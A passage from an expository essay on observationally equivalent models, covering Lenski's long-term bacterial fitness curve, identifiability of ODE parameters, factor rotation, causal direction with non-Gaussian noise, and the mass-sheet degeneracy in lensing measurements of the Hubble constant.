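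If improvement sizes follow an exponential distribution, the predicted slowdown is too sharp. But Good and Desai could reproduce a wide range of slowing curves by choosing a different distribution. To fit Lenski's curve, they needed many small improvements and few large ones, with the number of improvements of size $s$ proportional to $s^{-2}e^{-s/\sigma}$ above a small minimum. The fit had a $p$-value of about 0.9, which means that about 90 per cent of data sets generated by the model would deviate from it at least as much as the real data.

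Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski had proposed the second model, in which the supply of mutations does not run out but their typical effect shrinks by a factor $f(X)$ as fitness rises. Good and Desai showed that this model can reproduce any rising curve with a suitable choice of $f$. With $f(X)=e^{-X/(2X_c)}$, it also gave a $p$-value of about 0.9.

The fitness data therefore could not show whether mutations interact, so Good and Desai also used DNA sequences from bacteria frozen at various times. By generation 40,000 the populations had accumulated about 60 mutations each, and Good and Desai estimated that fewer than 30 of these were neutral. Roughly half of the mutations had appeared after generation 10,000, when fitness was already rising much more slowly.

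In the model without interactions, one equation connects the two curves. Let $N$ be the population size and $U$ the total rate of beneficial mutations per cell. A mutation arises at any particular site at the rate $NU/L$ and takes over with a probability of about $2s$. To get the total rate at which mutations take over, we add up $2(NU/L)s$ for every improvement that the population has not yet made. But the sum of those remaining values of $s$ is just the fitness still to be gained, $X(\infty)-X(t)$. If $M_b$ is the number of beneficial mutations that have taken over, then

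$$\frac{dM_b}{dt}=2N\,\frac{U}{L}\,\left[X(\infty)-X(t)\right].$$

The distribution of $s$ does not appear in this equation. Good and Desai could choose the distribution to match the fitness curve, but they could then adjust only the overall scale of the mutation curve, not its shape. A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, so to imitate it the model needs a total possible gain far above the fitness reached so far. The bracket then changes little, and mutations should accumulate at a nearly constant rate, but the observed count rises more slowly after generation 10,000.

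With diminishing returns the connection is different. Mutations take over at a rate proportional to $f$, and each adds an amount proportional to $f$, so fitness rises at a rate proportional to $f^2$. The count therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the rate of fitness gain:

$$\frac{dM_b}{dt}=\frac{1}{\bar{s}}\sqrt{\dot X(0)\,\dot X(t)},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the typical effect of a successful mutation at the start and $\dot X$ is the rate of fitness gain. With the fitted fitness curve and $\bar{s}$ at 5 per cent, this gives about 22 beneficial mutations by generation 10,000 and 46 by generation 40,000, roughly what the sequences suggest.

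Both equations assume that one mutation takes over before the next appears. This is false for Lenski's bacteria, so Good and Desai based their conclusions on simulations that included clonal interference. They rejected the model without interactions because no setting of it matched both the fitness data and the mutation counts.

The diminishing-returns model came closer. Its best settings predicted slightly too few mutations early on and too many later. They also required more than a quarter of all point mutations (changes to a single DNA letter) to raise fitness by over 1 per cent, which Good and Desai called wildly unrealistic. When they capped how much a single mutation could raise fitness, the required rates became more believable. The small errors in the counts remained, but this modified version was the only simple model they did not rule out.

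Neither curve can separate the effect of shorter growing periods from that of mutations' shrinking effects on growth rate. Both causes reduce a mutation's chance of taking over and its proportional benefit by the same factor, so the square-root rule holds for any mixture of the two.

### Two epochs instead of one curve

Good and Desai also asked whether the slowdown had continued throughout the experiment. Most of the slowdown happened early, and nearly two-thirds of the total gain came in the first 5,000 generations. They proposed two epochs, the first lasting about 10,000 generations and involving strong but unspecified interactions. In the second, the distribution of the available mutations' effects stays the same.

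In the second epoch, both fitness and the mutation count rise linearly. In the best fit, fitness increases by about 0.2 per cent and the count by about 1.1 mutations every 1,000 generations. This model also fitted the fitness data with a $p$-value of about 0.9. Its likelihood was only slightly lower than that of the diminishing-returns models, and the difference disappeared when Good and Desai started from generation 15,000 instead of 10,000.

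The comparison gives the two-epoch model an advantage, because it assumes the first epoch was certain to produce the early data. A specific model of those 10,000 generations would also have to assign some probability to other outcomes. Good and Desai described their estimates as merely consistent with the data.

Lenski and colleagues report that fitness rose by 2.4 per cent between generations 40,000 and 50,000 and by 2.7 per cent over the following 10,000. The power law had predicted that the second gain would be about 0.4 percentage points smaller than the first. A steady rise fits these figures slightly better, but the nine populations varied too much for the difference to be statistically significant.

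### Does the surviving evidence fit Frank's class?

Frank wrote that the power law contains only the information in three assumptions: mutants with very high fitness are rare, the upper tail of their fitness falls as a power law, and the number of candidates grows linearly with time. In this view, no generative model that matches the curve can add anything to these assumptions.

Good and Desai's model without interactions matches the curve differently, because fitness in it is the sum of many improvements rather than the best of many draws. The late part of the curve depends on small improvements, since the large ones have already taken over. The tail that Frank requires is not enough to produce the curve. The distribution Good and Desai chose has roughly that tail, because an exponential tail in the logarithm of fitness is a power-law tail in fitness. But the exponential distribution also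 has such a tail, and it gave the wrong curve. Fitness can also follow a power law without the tail. In González Casanova and colleagues' model, every mutation has the same effect on growth, so there is no tail, yet fitness still follows a power law with a different exponent.

Frank's class is too narrow if it consists of the models that satisfy the three assumptions. Frank also describes the class as all the models that produce the pattern. That definition includes the model without interactions, but the three assumptions then no longer describe what the members have in common. Frank allowed that general models other than extreme value theory could match the curve, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the curve contains only those assumptions.

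What the matching models do share is a relation between average fitness and its rate of increase. Differentiating the power law gives

$$\frac{1}{w}\frac{dw}{dt}=ab\,w^{-1/a},$$

so with $a=0.095$ the proportional rate of gain falls as about the 10.5th power of fitness. This is only the observed curve in another form, and it doesn't tell us whether the mutations are running out, losing their effect or competing with one another.

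Frank's derivation, if taken literally as a mechanism, also has trouble explaining the mutation counts. Good and Desai tested a similar model, in which every combination of genes has a fitness drawn independently from the same distribution. It reproduced the fitness curve, but its formula gives only six or seven beneficial mutations by generation 40,000, whereas the sequences suggested more than 30. In Frank's version, a new candidate beats all earlier ones about $\ln(1+bt)$ times, or roughly five times by the same generation. Each winner could carry several mutations, but the theory would then need another assumption about how many.

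Good and Desai nevertheless thought their results supported Frank's broader point. They suggested that the "symmetry group" of the fitness curve may be large, and that the symmetry breaks once the mutation counts are included. Although Frank was wrong about what the curve does reveal, he was right that the curve alone reveals little about the process.

### Measuring the effects of single mutations

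The models also make different predictions about what happens to an individual mutation as the bacteria evolve. In *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024) tested this by inserting pieces of DNA throughout the genomes of the ancestor and its descendants. They let the mutants compete in bulk and used sequencing to track how common each became.

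In one population, 6.8 per cent of insertions were beneficial in the ancestor, 4.3 per cent at generation 2,000 and 3.2 per cent at generation 15,000. The supply of beneficial mutations shrank, but too little to explain the slowdown. Between generations 2,000 and 15,000, the rate of adaptation given by the fitted power law fell nearly sevenfold, while the beneficial share fell by only a quarter. Johnson, Reddy and Desai (2023), in *Epistasis and evolution*, describe an earlier experiment in which Wünsche and colleagues found that the average benefit of beneficial mutations in Lenski's populations had dropped sharply. They concluded that this drop, not a smaller number of beneficial mutations, was the main cause of the slowdown.

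Which mutations were beneficial also changed over time. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, only 5.9 per cent still helped at generation 2,000, while about 77 per cent had become neutral and 17 per cent harmful. This result directly contradicts the model without interactions, in which a mutation keeps its effect until the population acquires it.

A looser version of that model can explain part of the change. If several mutations would disable the same cellular process, the first to spread through the population makes the others useless. Couce and colleagues found that beneficial insertions in the ancestor often fell in groups of genes that work together, as this explanation predicts. But most insertions that were beneficial at generation 2,000 had been neutral or harmful in the ancestor, which would not happen if the population were only running out of improvements.

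The measurements also rule out the simplest form of diminishing returns, in which every mutation's benefit shrinks by the same factor. Good and Desai had already rejected it on mathematical grounds. With most choices of that factor, the combined effect of two mutations would depend on their order, which is impossible if both orders produce the same genome. A factor that falls linearly as fitness rises avoids this problem, but it leads to the hyperbola, which fitted the data badly. Diminishing returns can therefore hold only on average.

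Johnson and colleagues describe a model in which this average arises from many irregular interactions. A fitter bacterium tends to have more gene combinations that work well, so a mutation that affects many of them is likely to disrupt more. As fitness rises, some mutations become more beneficial and others less, but the average benefit falls. The model predicts that the rate of adaptation will decline as a power law.

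It also predicts that the effects of beneficial mutations will follow an exponential distribution once the bacteria are well adapted. Couce and colleagues found this distribution at generations 2,000 and 15,000, but clearly not in the ancestor. This gives Frank's tail assumption some support for the later bacteria but none for the start of the curve, where fitness rose fastest. However, insertions usually destroy a gene's function, so the experiment largely missed beneficial mutations that alter a function more subtly.

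### What if fitness has another definition?

All these explanations take the fitness curve as given, but its shape depends partly on how biologists define fitness. The measure $w$ compares how much each competitor grows for every generation of the ancestor. Fink and Manhart also calculated fitness per growth cycle, which is the difference between the two logarithms instead of their ratio:

$$s_{\text{cycle}}=\ln\frac{B_1}{B_0}-\ln\frac{A_1}{A_0}.$$

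The two measures can rank populations differently. In the competition where the ancestor multiplies 21-fold and the evolved population 177-fold, $w$ is 1.70 and $s_{\text{cycle}}$ is 2.13. Suppose a second evolved population uses more glucose per new cell, so the food runs out sooner. The ancestor then multiplies 15-fold and the second population 110-fold, which gives a $w$ of 1.74 and an $s_{\text{cycle}}$ of 1.99. The second population is fitter than the first per generation but less fit per cycle. Lenski's bacteria did evolve to produce less biomass from their food, and Fink and Manhart found that the two measures ranked the twelve populations differently at almost every time point.

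The long-term trend was more robust. The power law fitted better than the hyperbola under both definitions, so the evidence against a ceiling in this experiment does not depend on which definition is used.

The exponent is less certain because it depends partly on which formula is fitted. The 2013 paper fitted $w=(1+bt)^a$ and got an exponent of 0.095, while Fink and Manhart fitted $w-1=(\alpha t)^\beta$ and got 0.30. Yet the two formulas give almost the same fitness. The 2013 formula gives about 1.46 at generation 10,000 and 1.70 at generation 50,000, and Fink and Manhart's gives about 1.45 and 1.73. A model that reproduces either exponent is therefore matching the choice of formula as well as the behavior of the bacteria.

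Whether two mutations appear to interact can also depend on how fitness is defined. In Fink and Manhart's simulated competitions, two mutations that each added a fixed amount to the growth rate had exactly additive effects on fitness per generation, so they showed no interaction by that measure. The second mutation added less than expected to fitness per cycle, because the faster bacteria used up the glucose sooner. A biologist who measured only fitness per cycle would therefore report diminishing returns.

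Fink and Manhart also constructed a hypothetical population in which whether fitness reaches a ceiling depends on how it is defined. The bacteria first eliminate the delay before growth, then reach a maximum growth rate, while steadily producing less biomass from the same food. Their fitness per cycle levels off early, but their fitness per generation keeps rising because the falling yield leaves the ancestor with fewer generations in each competition.

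## How do you find every model that the data cannot tell apart?

Biologists thought of the rival explanations of Lenski's fitness curve one at a time. If we can write down the whole space of models, we can often calculate the complete equivalence class instead. We work out the distribution of data that each model predicts. Then we look for changes to the model that leave this distribution the same, and for combinations of parameters that none of those changes affect. If the changes connect every pair of equivalent models, these combinations contain everything the data can determine.

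### A decay model with four unknowns

Suppose a patient receives an injection of a drug, which the kidneys remove at a rate $a$ and the liver at a rate $b$. The amount $x$ in the blood then follows

$$x'=-(a+b)\,x,$$

where $x'$ is the rate of change of $x$. A sensor shows $y=cx$, but nobody knows its sensitivity $c$ or the dose $x_0$. The readings follow the curve

$$y(t)=c\,x_0\,e^{-(a+b)t}.$$

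The reading at the start gives $cx_0$, and the speed of the decline gives $a+b$. To see whether the curve contains anything more, change the four parameters by small amounts $\delta a$, $\delta b$, $\delta c$ and $\delta x_0$. The reading at time $t$ changes by approximately

$$\delta y=y\left[\frac{\delta c}{c}+\frac{\delta x_0}{x_0}-t\,(\delta a+\delta b)\right].$$

This is zero at every time only if $\delta a+\delta b=0$ and $\delta c/c+\delta x_0/x_0=0$. We can therefore move some of the removal from the kidneys to the liver, or multiply the sensitivity by any factor and divide the dose by the same factor. Neither change alters $a+b$ or $cx_0$, so the four parameters reduce to these two combinations.

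If the readings start at 100 and decline at a rate of 0.3 per hour, the kidneys may account for 0.1 and the liver for 0.2, or the other way round. The dose may be 50 milligrams with a sensitivity of 2, or 25 milligrams with a sensitivity of 4. Random errors in the readings do not change the classes if the errors have the same distribution in every model, because models with the same curve then predict the same distribution of data.

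Suppose a nurse finds a record showing that the dose was 50 milligrams. The sensitivity must then be 2, and we can work out how much of the drug was in the blood at any time. But the record doesn't help us separate the effect of the kidneys from that of the liver. For that we would need a different kind of measurement, such as the amount of the drug in the urine.

Results like these usually have exceptions at special values. For example, if the dose was zero, the sensor always reads zero, and we learn nothing about the rate of decline. The results also assume perfect data, and real readings may barely constrain a quantity that is identifiable in principle.

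### Eliminating the variables that nobody measured

Most models have variables that nobody measures and equations that nobody can solve with a simple formula. The usual method is to eliminate the hidden variables from the equations. Alsammani (2026), in *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia*, gives an example in which a drug moves between the blood and another tissue:

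$$x_1'=-(k+p)\,x_1+r\,x_2+u,\qquad x_2'=p\,x_1-r\,x_2.$$

Here $x_1$ is the amount in the blood, $x_2$ is the amount in the tissue, and $u$ is the known rate of an infusion into the blood. The drug leaves the body at a rate $k$, passes into the tissue at a rate $p$ and returns at a rate $r$. Suppose we can measure only the tissue, so $y=x_2$. The second equation gives $x_1=(y'+ry)/p$, and substituting this into the first gives

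$$y''+(k+p+r)\,y'+k\,r\,y=p\,u.$$

The hidden variable no longer appears, so if the infusion varies enough, a perfect record of $u$ and $y$ determines the three coefficients, and therefore $p$, $k+r$ and $kr$. But $k$ and $r$ appear only in their sum and product, so we can find the two values but not which is which. If the values are 0.1 and 0.5 per hour, the drug may leave the body slowly and return from the tissue quickly, or the reverse. Under a steady infusion the amount in the blood settles at $u/k$, so the two models predict amounts in the blood that differ by a factor of five, even though they predict exactly the same amount in the tissue.

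Alsammani shows that measuring the blood instead of the tissue makes all three rates identifiable, even if the infusion pump's calibration is unknown. Without an infusion, and with unknown starting amounts, measuring either the blood or the tissue determines only $k+p+r$ and $kr$, so none of the three rates is identifiable.

Reading identifiability off the coefficients can also give the wrong answer. In an example that Alsammani takes from Hoon Hong and colleagues, $x$ is constant over time and the measured outputs are $y_1=x$ and $y_2=\theta x+\theta^2$. One experiment yields only two numbers. If $y_1=1$ and $y_2=6$, $\theta$ can be either 2 or −3, even though it appears as a coefficient in $y_2=\theta y_1+\theta^2$, which suggests that it is identifiable. A second experiment with $x=2$ would determine $\theta$, because $y_2$ would be 8 if $\theta=2$ and 3 if $\theta=-3$.

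Several programs automate these calculations. StructuralIdentifiability.jl, a free package for the programming language Julia, eliminates the hidden variables and lists the identifiable combinations. DAISY and the web application COMBOS also use elimination. SIAN, GenSSI and STRIKE-GOLDD expand the output in powers of time instead. In the decay model, the first two coefficients of this expansion are $cx_0$ and $-(a+b)cx_0$. The later coefficients add no information because they all follow from these two.

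For Hong's example, DAISY wrongly reports that one experiment identifies $\theta$, while StructuralIdentifiability.jl checks the condition that fails here and prints a warning. *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025) notes that most packages assume the condition holds. The assumption rarely matters, since according to Alsammani only one model in a standard benchmark collection failed the check.

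### Searching for symmetries

We can also search for symmetries directly, as with the small changes in the decay model. Borgqvist and colleagues let the parameters and hidden variables change together, and require every measured output to stay the same at every moment. This also shows which hidden variables we can reconstruct from the data. In the decay model, we can't reconstruct the amount of drug in the blood until we know the dose.

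Looking only for the simplest symmetries can miss parameters that are not identifiable. Mario Castro and Rob de Boer had proposed a test that multiplies each unknown by a factor and checks whether any factors other than 1 leave the equations unchanged. Villaverde and Massonis (2021), in *On testing structural identifiability by a simple scaling method*, applied it to the FitzHugh–Nagumo model of a nerve cell. The test found no such factors, which implied that all four parameters were identifiable, but two of them are not, because the model has a symmetry that adds amounts to the unknowns instead of multiplying them. Castro and de Boer (2021), in *The limitations, dangers, and benefits of simple methods for testing identifiability*, agreed that their test can miss such problems. Finding a symmetry that alters a parameter proves that the parameter is not identifiable, but failing to find one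 proves little unless the search covered every kind of symmetry.

Even a complete search for small changes will miss the exchange of $k$ and $r$, because no gradual path of equivalent models leads from one version to the other. *Structural Identifiability and Discrete Symmetries* (Rey Barreiro, Baberuxki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for finding such jumps. The method involves much harder equations, and the researchers had to simplify one of their four examples, a model of an epidemic with quarantine. In that model they found a second, equivalent set of parameter values that would be hard to guess from the equations. But for realistic values of the original parameters, the second set requires a negative number of infected people, so we can ignore it.

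Other alternatives are plausible. Alsammani describes a model of cholera in which people infect one another directly and also through contaminated water. If health officials record only new cases, they can't tell the rate at which patients recover from the rate at which the germs die in the water. Swapping the two rates leaves the predicted cases unchanged only if the strength of transmission through water and the number of people infected at the start also change. In one simulation, recovery at a rate of 0.5 and germ death at 0.25 gave the same case curve as the reverse, to within $10^{-13}$, after the strength of water transmission dropped from 0.2 to 0.125. Yet the share of the population infected at a given time differed by up to 9 percentage points between the two versions.

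Knowing which rate is larger would be enough, but that information has to come from another source. Measurements of HIV in the blood leave a similar ambiguity, and Alsammani cites separate estimates that a virus particle survives for about 0.3 days and an infected cell for about 2.2 days.

Some equivalence classes have no simple symmetry behind them. Suppose a model predicts a reading of $\theta^3-3\theta$. A reading of 0 fits three values of $\theta$, namely 0 and about ±1.73, but a reading of 10 fits only one, about 2.61. The formula that leads from one value to the others is

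$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\theta\pm\sqrt{12-3\theta^2}\right),$$

which gives real numbers only when $\theta$ lies between −2 and 2. Here it is easier to solve for every $\theta$ that gives the same reading than to look for a symmetry. Frank's advice to look for symmetries therefore does not suit every model.

### Rotating the factors

Psychologists use factor analysis to explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, or factors. Suppose that verbal ability $V$ and mathematical ability $M$ are independent, and that each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Apart from random errors, pupils' scores on three tests, measured from the average, are

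$$\text{reading}=0.8V,\qquad \text{arithmetic}=0.8M,\qquad \text{word problems}=0.5V+0.5M.$$

Now define $G=(V+M)/\sqrt2$ and $D=(V-M)/\sqrt2$. The same scores become

$$\text{reading}=0.57G+0.57D,\qquad \text{arithmetic}=0.57G-0.57D,\qquad \text{word problems}=0.71G.$$

In this version the scores depend on general ability and on a leaning towards words over numbers. $G$ and $D$ are also independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, because rotating a round Gaussian cloud doesn't change its shape. Both versions therefore assign the same probability to any given set of scores, as does any version produced by rotating through a different angle.

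*Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) describes the long dispute over rotating factors. Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Textbooks still repeat this objection to rotation, but they also report that rotating the factors often makes them easier to interpret.

Rohe and Zeng use Maxwell's theorem, the rule behind the dartboard example, to resolve the conflict. If the factors are independent but not Gaussian, some rotations change their joint distribution. Suppose nine pupils in ten have average verbal ability, so $V=0$, and the same holds independently for $M$. About 18 per cent of pupils are then unusual in one ability only, and 1 per cent in both. If we plot $V$ against $M$, most of the unusual pupils lie on one of the axes. If we plot $G$ against $D$, most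 lie on the diagonals, where $G$ and $D$ have the same size. $G$ and $D$ are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because anyone who knows $G$ can usually work out the size of $D$. An analyst who assumes independent factors can therefore rule out this rotation. The only choices left are the order of the factors and their signs.

Varimax, the most popular rotation method, turns the factors towards such streaks. Rohe and Zeng proved that it recovers independent factors whose tails are heavier than a Gaussian's. They measured tail weight by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for every Gaussian. A factor that equals zero more than five-sixths of the time always has a kurtosis above 3. The streaks were clear in the words used in 300,000 *New York Times* articles.

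If the factors are almost Gaussian, though, the method may need a very large sample. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, derived a sample size that is enough to recover the rotation. When the kurtosis is close to 3, the Gaussian value, this sample size grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance from 3, so it is about a hundred times as large for a kurtosis of 3.01 as for one of 3.1. It is unclear whether a smaller sample would be enough.

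Analysts can also remove the ambiguity by restricting how the tests depend on the factors. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) describes an old rule under which the first test depends only on the first factor, the second test only on the first two, and so on. If we list reading first and arithmetic second, the rule selects verbal and mathematical ability. If we list word problems first and reading second, it selects general ability and the leaning towards words. We can't tell from the scores which order is right, because both versions fit them equally well.

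A newer rule requires each factor to have at least two tests that depend on it alone. Such tests correlate especially strongly with each other, so an analyst can identify them from the data, but only under further assumptions. Independence and heavy tails are easier to check, since the analyst can look for streaks and test whether the rotated factors are independent.

### Which variable is the cause?

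Let $X$ follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let

$$Y=0.8X+\text{noise},$$

where the noise is an independent bell curve with a variance of 0.36. The variance of $Y$ is then $0.64+0.36=1$, and the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.8. Now reverse the roles, so that $Y$ has a variance of 1 and $X=0.8Y+\text{noise}$, again with a noise variance of 0.36. Both variances are still 1 and the covariance is still 0.8. These numbers and the zero means determine a joint Gaussian distribution completely, so no amount of data on $X$ and $Y$ can separate the two models.

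The two models still predict different effects of an intervention. If an experimenter sets $X$ to 1, the mean of $Y$ becomes 0.8 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second, where $X$ has no effect on $Y$. Among cases where $X$ happens to be 1, the mean of $Y$ is 0.8 in both.

This is the rotation problem again. In the first model, $X$ and the noise divided by 0.6 are independent normal variables with variance 1. Rotating this pair by about 37 degrees gives the corresponding pair in the reversed model, apart from a change of sign.

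With more variables, the data can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no loops. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, call two graphs equivalent if they can produce the same probability distributions. They found that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they link the same pairs of variables and, wherever arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third variable in one graph, they also do so in the other.

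The graphs $A\to B\to C$, $A\leftarrow B\leftarrow C$ and $A\leftarrow B\to C$ are equivalent because $P(A)P(B\mid A)=P(B)P(A\mid B)$, so we can translate the probabilities for one graph into those for another. In all three, $A$ and $C$ are independent once we know $B$. The graph $A\to B\leftarrow C$ has the same links but belongs to a different class. For example, a flat battery ($A$) and an empty fuel tank ($C$) each stop a car from starting ($B$). The two faults are unrelated in general, but if the car won't start and the battery is fine, the tank is more likely to be empty.

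We can start from any model in a class and reach all the others by reversing one arrow at a time. Each arrow we reverse must connect two variables that have the same direct causes apart from each other. Verma and Pearl summarize the class in a single diagram that keeps an arrowhead only where all the members agree on its direction. For models with just two linked variables, the diagram is a line without arrowheads.

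The rule describes what graphs produce in general, but a particular distribution may be misleading. Suppose that $Y=2X+\text{noise}$ and $Z=3Y-6X+\text{noise}$. The two effects of $X$ on $Z$ cancel exactly, so $X$ and $Z$ are independent. An investigator who assumed that this independence meant there was no arrow between $X$ and $Z$ would infer $X\to Y\leftarrow Z$, and wrongly conclude that $Z$ affects $Y$ rather than the reverse. Verma and Pearl cite an argument that exact cancellations have probability zero. But a near-cancellation can look exact in a finite sample, and a self-regulating system may cancel effects systematically.

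### What non-Gaussian noise adds

Since the reversal is a rotation, non-Gaussian noise can reveal the causal direction. *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* (Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues, 2006) proved that the full causal graph is identifiable if the effects are linear and form no loops, there are no hidden common causes, and the noise terms are independent and non-Gaussian.

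Shimizu and colleagues assume continuous noise, but noise with only two values makes the arithmetic easier. Let $X$ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $Y=0.8X+\text{noise}$, where the noise is 0.6 or −0.6 with equal probability. The variances and the covariance are the same as before. Now calculate what would be the noise in the reversed model, $X-0.8Y$:

| $X$ | Noise | $Y$ | $X-0.8Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
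| 1 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.12 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.84 |
| −1 | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.12 |

The last column is uncorrelated with $Y$, but it is small when $Y$ is far from zero and large when $Y$ is close to zero. The reversed model is wrong because it requires noise that is independent of $Y$. In the original direction, the noise is equally likely to be 0.6 or −0.6 whatever the value of $X$.

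For larger graphs, Shimizu and colleagues first find the independent noise terms, much as Rohe and Zeng find factors, and then look for an order in which each variable depends only on earlier ones. In simulations with five variables, their method misclassified 9.8 per cent of the possible links as present or absent with 1,000 observations, and 3.4 per cent with 10,000.

The method works less well the closer the noise is to Gaussian. Noise often combines many small influences, which bring it closer to Gaussian by the central limit theorem. *GaussDetect-LiNGAM* (2025) notes that real noise may be non-Gaussian without anyone being able to detect it, and proposes testing for independence in the reversed model instead of testing the shape of the noise directly.

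An investigator can fit a line in both directions and test each time whether the remaining noise is independent of the supposed cause. If only one direction passes, that is evidence for it. If both pass, the noise may be Gaussian or the sample too small. If both clearly fail, at least one assumption is false. *Statistical Inference for Bivariate Functional Causal Discovery* (2026) combines the test of independence with a test of whether the relation is linear. For larger sets of variables, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Linear Non-Gaussian Structural Equation Models* (2023) offers a formal test that doesn't require knowing the graph.

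Such tests can expose a false assumption, but Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that observational data can never fully confirm the assumptions, and that only controlled experiments can verify a causal model. One reason is that a hidden common cause can go undetected. Let $X$ be the reading of a perfectly accurate thermometer and $Y$ the electricity a town uses for air conditioning, and suppose $Y$ rises linearly with temperature, apart from independent non-Gaussian noise. Since $X$ always equals the temperature, the data will pass every test for a linear effect of $X$ on $Y$. Yet if someone tampers with the thermometer to make it read higher, the town will use no more electricity.

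## What if indistinguishable models disagree on the answer you need?

An equivalence class does no harm if all its models give the same answer to the question being asked. A doctor who only wants to know how fast a drug leaves the blood can ignore how much of it the kidneys and the liver each remove. The class becomes a problem when its models disagree about the quantity the research was meant to measure. This happened to astronomers measuring the expansion of the universe and to biologists reconstructing the history of living species. Both fields can now write down the equivalence class exactly, and in both, earlier results looked more precise than the data alone could justify.

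### Timing the flicker of a quasar

Distant galaxies recede from us at speeds proportional to their distance. The Hubble constant, $H_0$, is the speed per unit of distance, roughly 70 kilometres per second for every megaparsec (3.26 million light years). Observations of the early universe, extrapolated to today with the standard cosmological model, give 67.4 ± 0.5. Measurements in the nearby universe give 73.5 ± 0.8. If neither figure is mistaken, that cosmological model is wrong, so astronomers want a third method that shares no steps with the other two.

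Gravitational lenses are one example. Occasionally a galaxy lies almost exactly in front of a quasar, the bright and variable centre of a more distant galaxy. The nearer galaxy's gravity bends the quasar's light, so we see two or four images of the quasar. When the quasar brightens, the images brighten one after another, often days or weeks apart, because their light takes different routes to us.

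The positions of the images are angles, so they give the shape of the arrangement but not its size. The delay supplies the size. For images at $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ it is

$$\Delta t=\frac{D}{c}\left[\tau(\theta_A)-\tau(\theta_B)\right],\qquad \tau(\theta)=\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\beta)^2-\psi(\theta),$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, $\beta$ is where the quasar would appear without the lens, and $\psi$ describes the gravity of the lens galaxy. The first term of $\tau$ comes from the detour and the second from the effect of gravity on the travel time. $D$ combines the distances to the galaxy, to the quasar and between the two. All such distances are inversely proportional to $H_0$, so a measured delay and a model of the galaxy's mass together yield $H_0$.

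If a simple lens bends every ray by 1 arcsecond towards its centre, a quasar 0.1 arcseconds off centre has one image 1.1 arcseconds from the centre and another 0.9 arcseconds from it on the opposite side. The two values of $\tau$ differ by 0.2 square arcseconds, and if $D$ is 3,000 megaparsecs, the delay is about 17 days.

### The mass-sheet transformation

Let $\kappa(\theta)$ be the galaxy's mass per unit of area on the sky, measured against a critical value. The mass-sheet transformation replaces it by

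$$\kappa\;\to\;\lambda\kappa+(1-\lambda),$$

which scales the galaxy's mass by $\lambda$ and adds a uniform sheet of density $1-\lambda$. If the galaxy bends light by an angle $\alpha(\theta)$, the images satisfy $\beta=\theta-\alpha(\theta)$. The sheet bends light by $(1-\lambda)\theta$, so after the transformation

$$\theta-\lambda\,\alpha(\theta)-(1-\lambda)\,\theta=\lambda\left[\theta-\alpha(\theta)\right]=\lambda\beta.$$

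The same images therefore fit a quasar at $\lambda\beta$ instead of $\beta$. Its host galaxy also shrinks by the factor $\lambda$, but nobody knows the galaxy's true size or position, and the relative brightness of the images stays the same.

The delay does change, because every difference in $\tau$ is multiplied by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.9$, the quasar in the example moves to 0.09 arcseconds and the images stay at 1.1 and 0.9, but the predicted delay falls from 17 days to 15. To match an observed delay of 17 days, an astronomer has to raise $D$ from 3,000 to about 3,330 megaparsecs. This lowers $H_0$ by 10 per cent, say from 74 to 67, which is more than the gap between the two disputed values.

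A broad core of dark matter can imitate an infinite sheet of mass over the small region where the images appear, although no galaxy contains such a sheet. Birrer, Shajib and colleagues (2020), in *TDCOSMO IV*, tested this on a simulated lens. When the core was three times as wide as the ring of images, the images fixed $\lambda$ only to within 10 per cent, and when it was more than five times as wide, only to within about 0.4. They then required that the core hold no more mass than a normal dark-matter halo and that the density never be negative, which still allowed $\lambda$ to range from about 0.85 to 1.07. If $H_0$ is 74 without the core, it could then be anywhere from 63 to 79.

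### How the error grew and shrank again

The H0LiCOW collaboration had reported a much narrower range. Wong, Suyu and colleagues (2019), in *H0LiCOW XIII. A 2.4% measurement of H0 from lensed quasars*, used six lenses and obtained 73.3 with an error of 2.4 per cent. The paper's title also reported a tension of 5.3 standard errors between measurements from the early and the late universe. Adding a seventh lens soon changed the result to 74.2 ± 1.6.

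These analyses described each lens galaxy's mass either as a power law in radius or as stars plus a standard halo of dark matter. The two descriptions gave consistent values of $H_0$, but both in effect set $\lambda$ to 1, because neither allows the kind of core that acts like a sheet. Their agreement therefore could not show whether $\lambda = 1$ was right.

Birrer, Shajib and colleagues reanalysed the same seven lenses with $\lambda$ free. The estimate changed little, from 74.2 to 74.5, but its uncertainty rose from about 2 per cent to about 8 per cent.

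The only evidence about $\lambda$ in this analysis came from the motions of stars in the lens galaxies. The typical spread of their speeds is proportional to $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.9 lowers a spread of 250 kilometres per second to 237. The square of the spread and the predicted delay are both proportional to $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ cancels in their ratio. That ratio gives the distance to the lens galaxy, which is the same for every member of the class. The distance also gives $H_0$, but the distance depends on the square of the speeds, so a 1 per cent error in the speeds becomes a 2 per cent error in $H_0$.

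The speeds are also ambiguous, because astronomers see only the part of a star's motion that points towards or away from us. The same average speed can come from more mass, or from less mass with stars on differently shaped orbits. Measuring the speeds at several distances from the galaxy's centre helps to distinguish these two possibilities.

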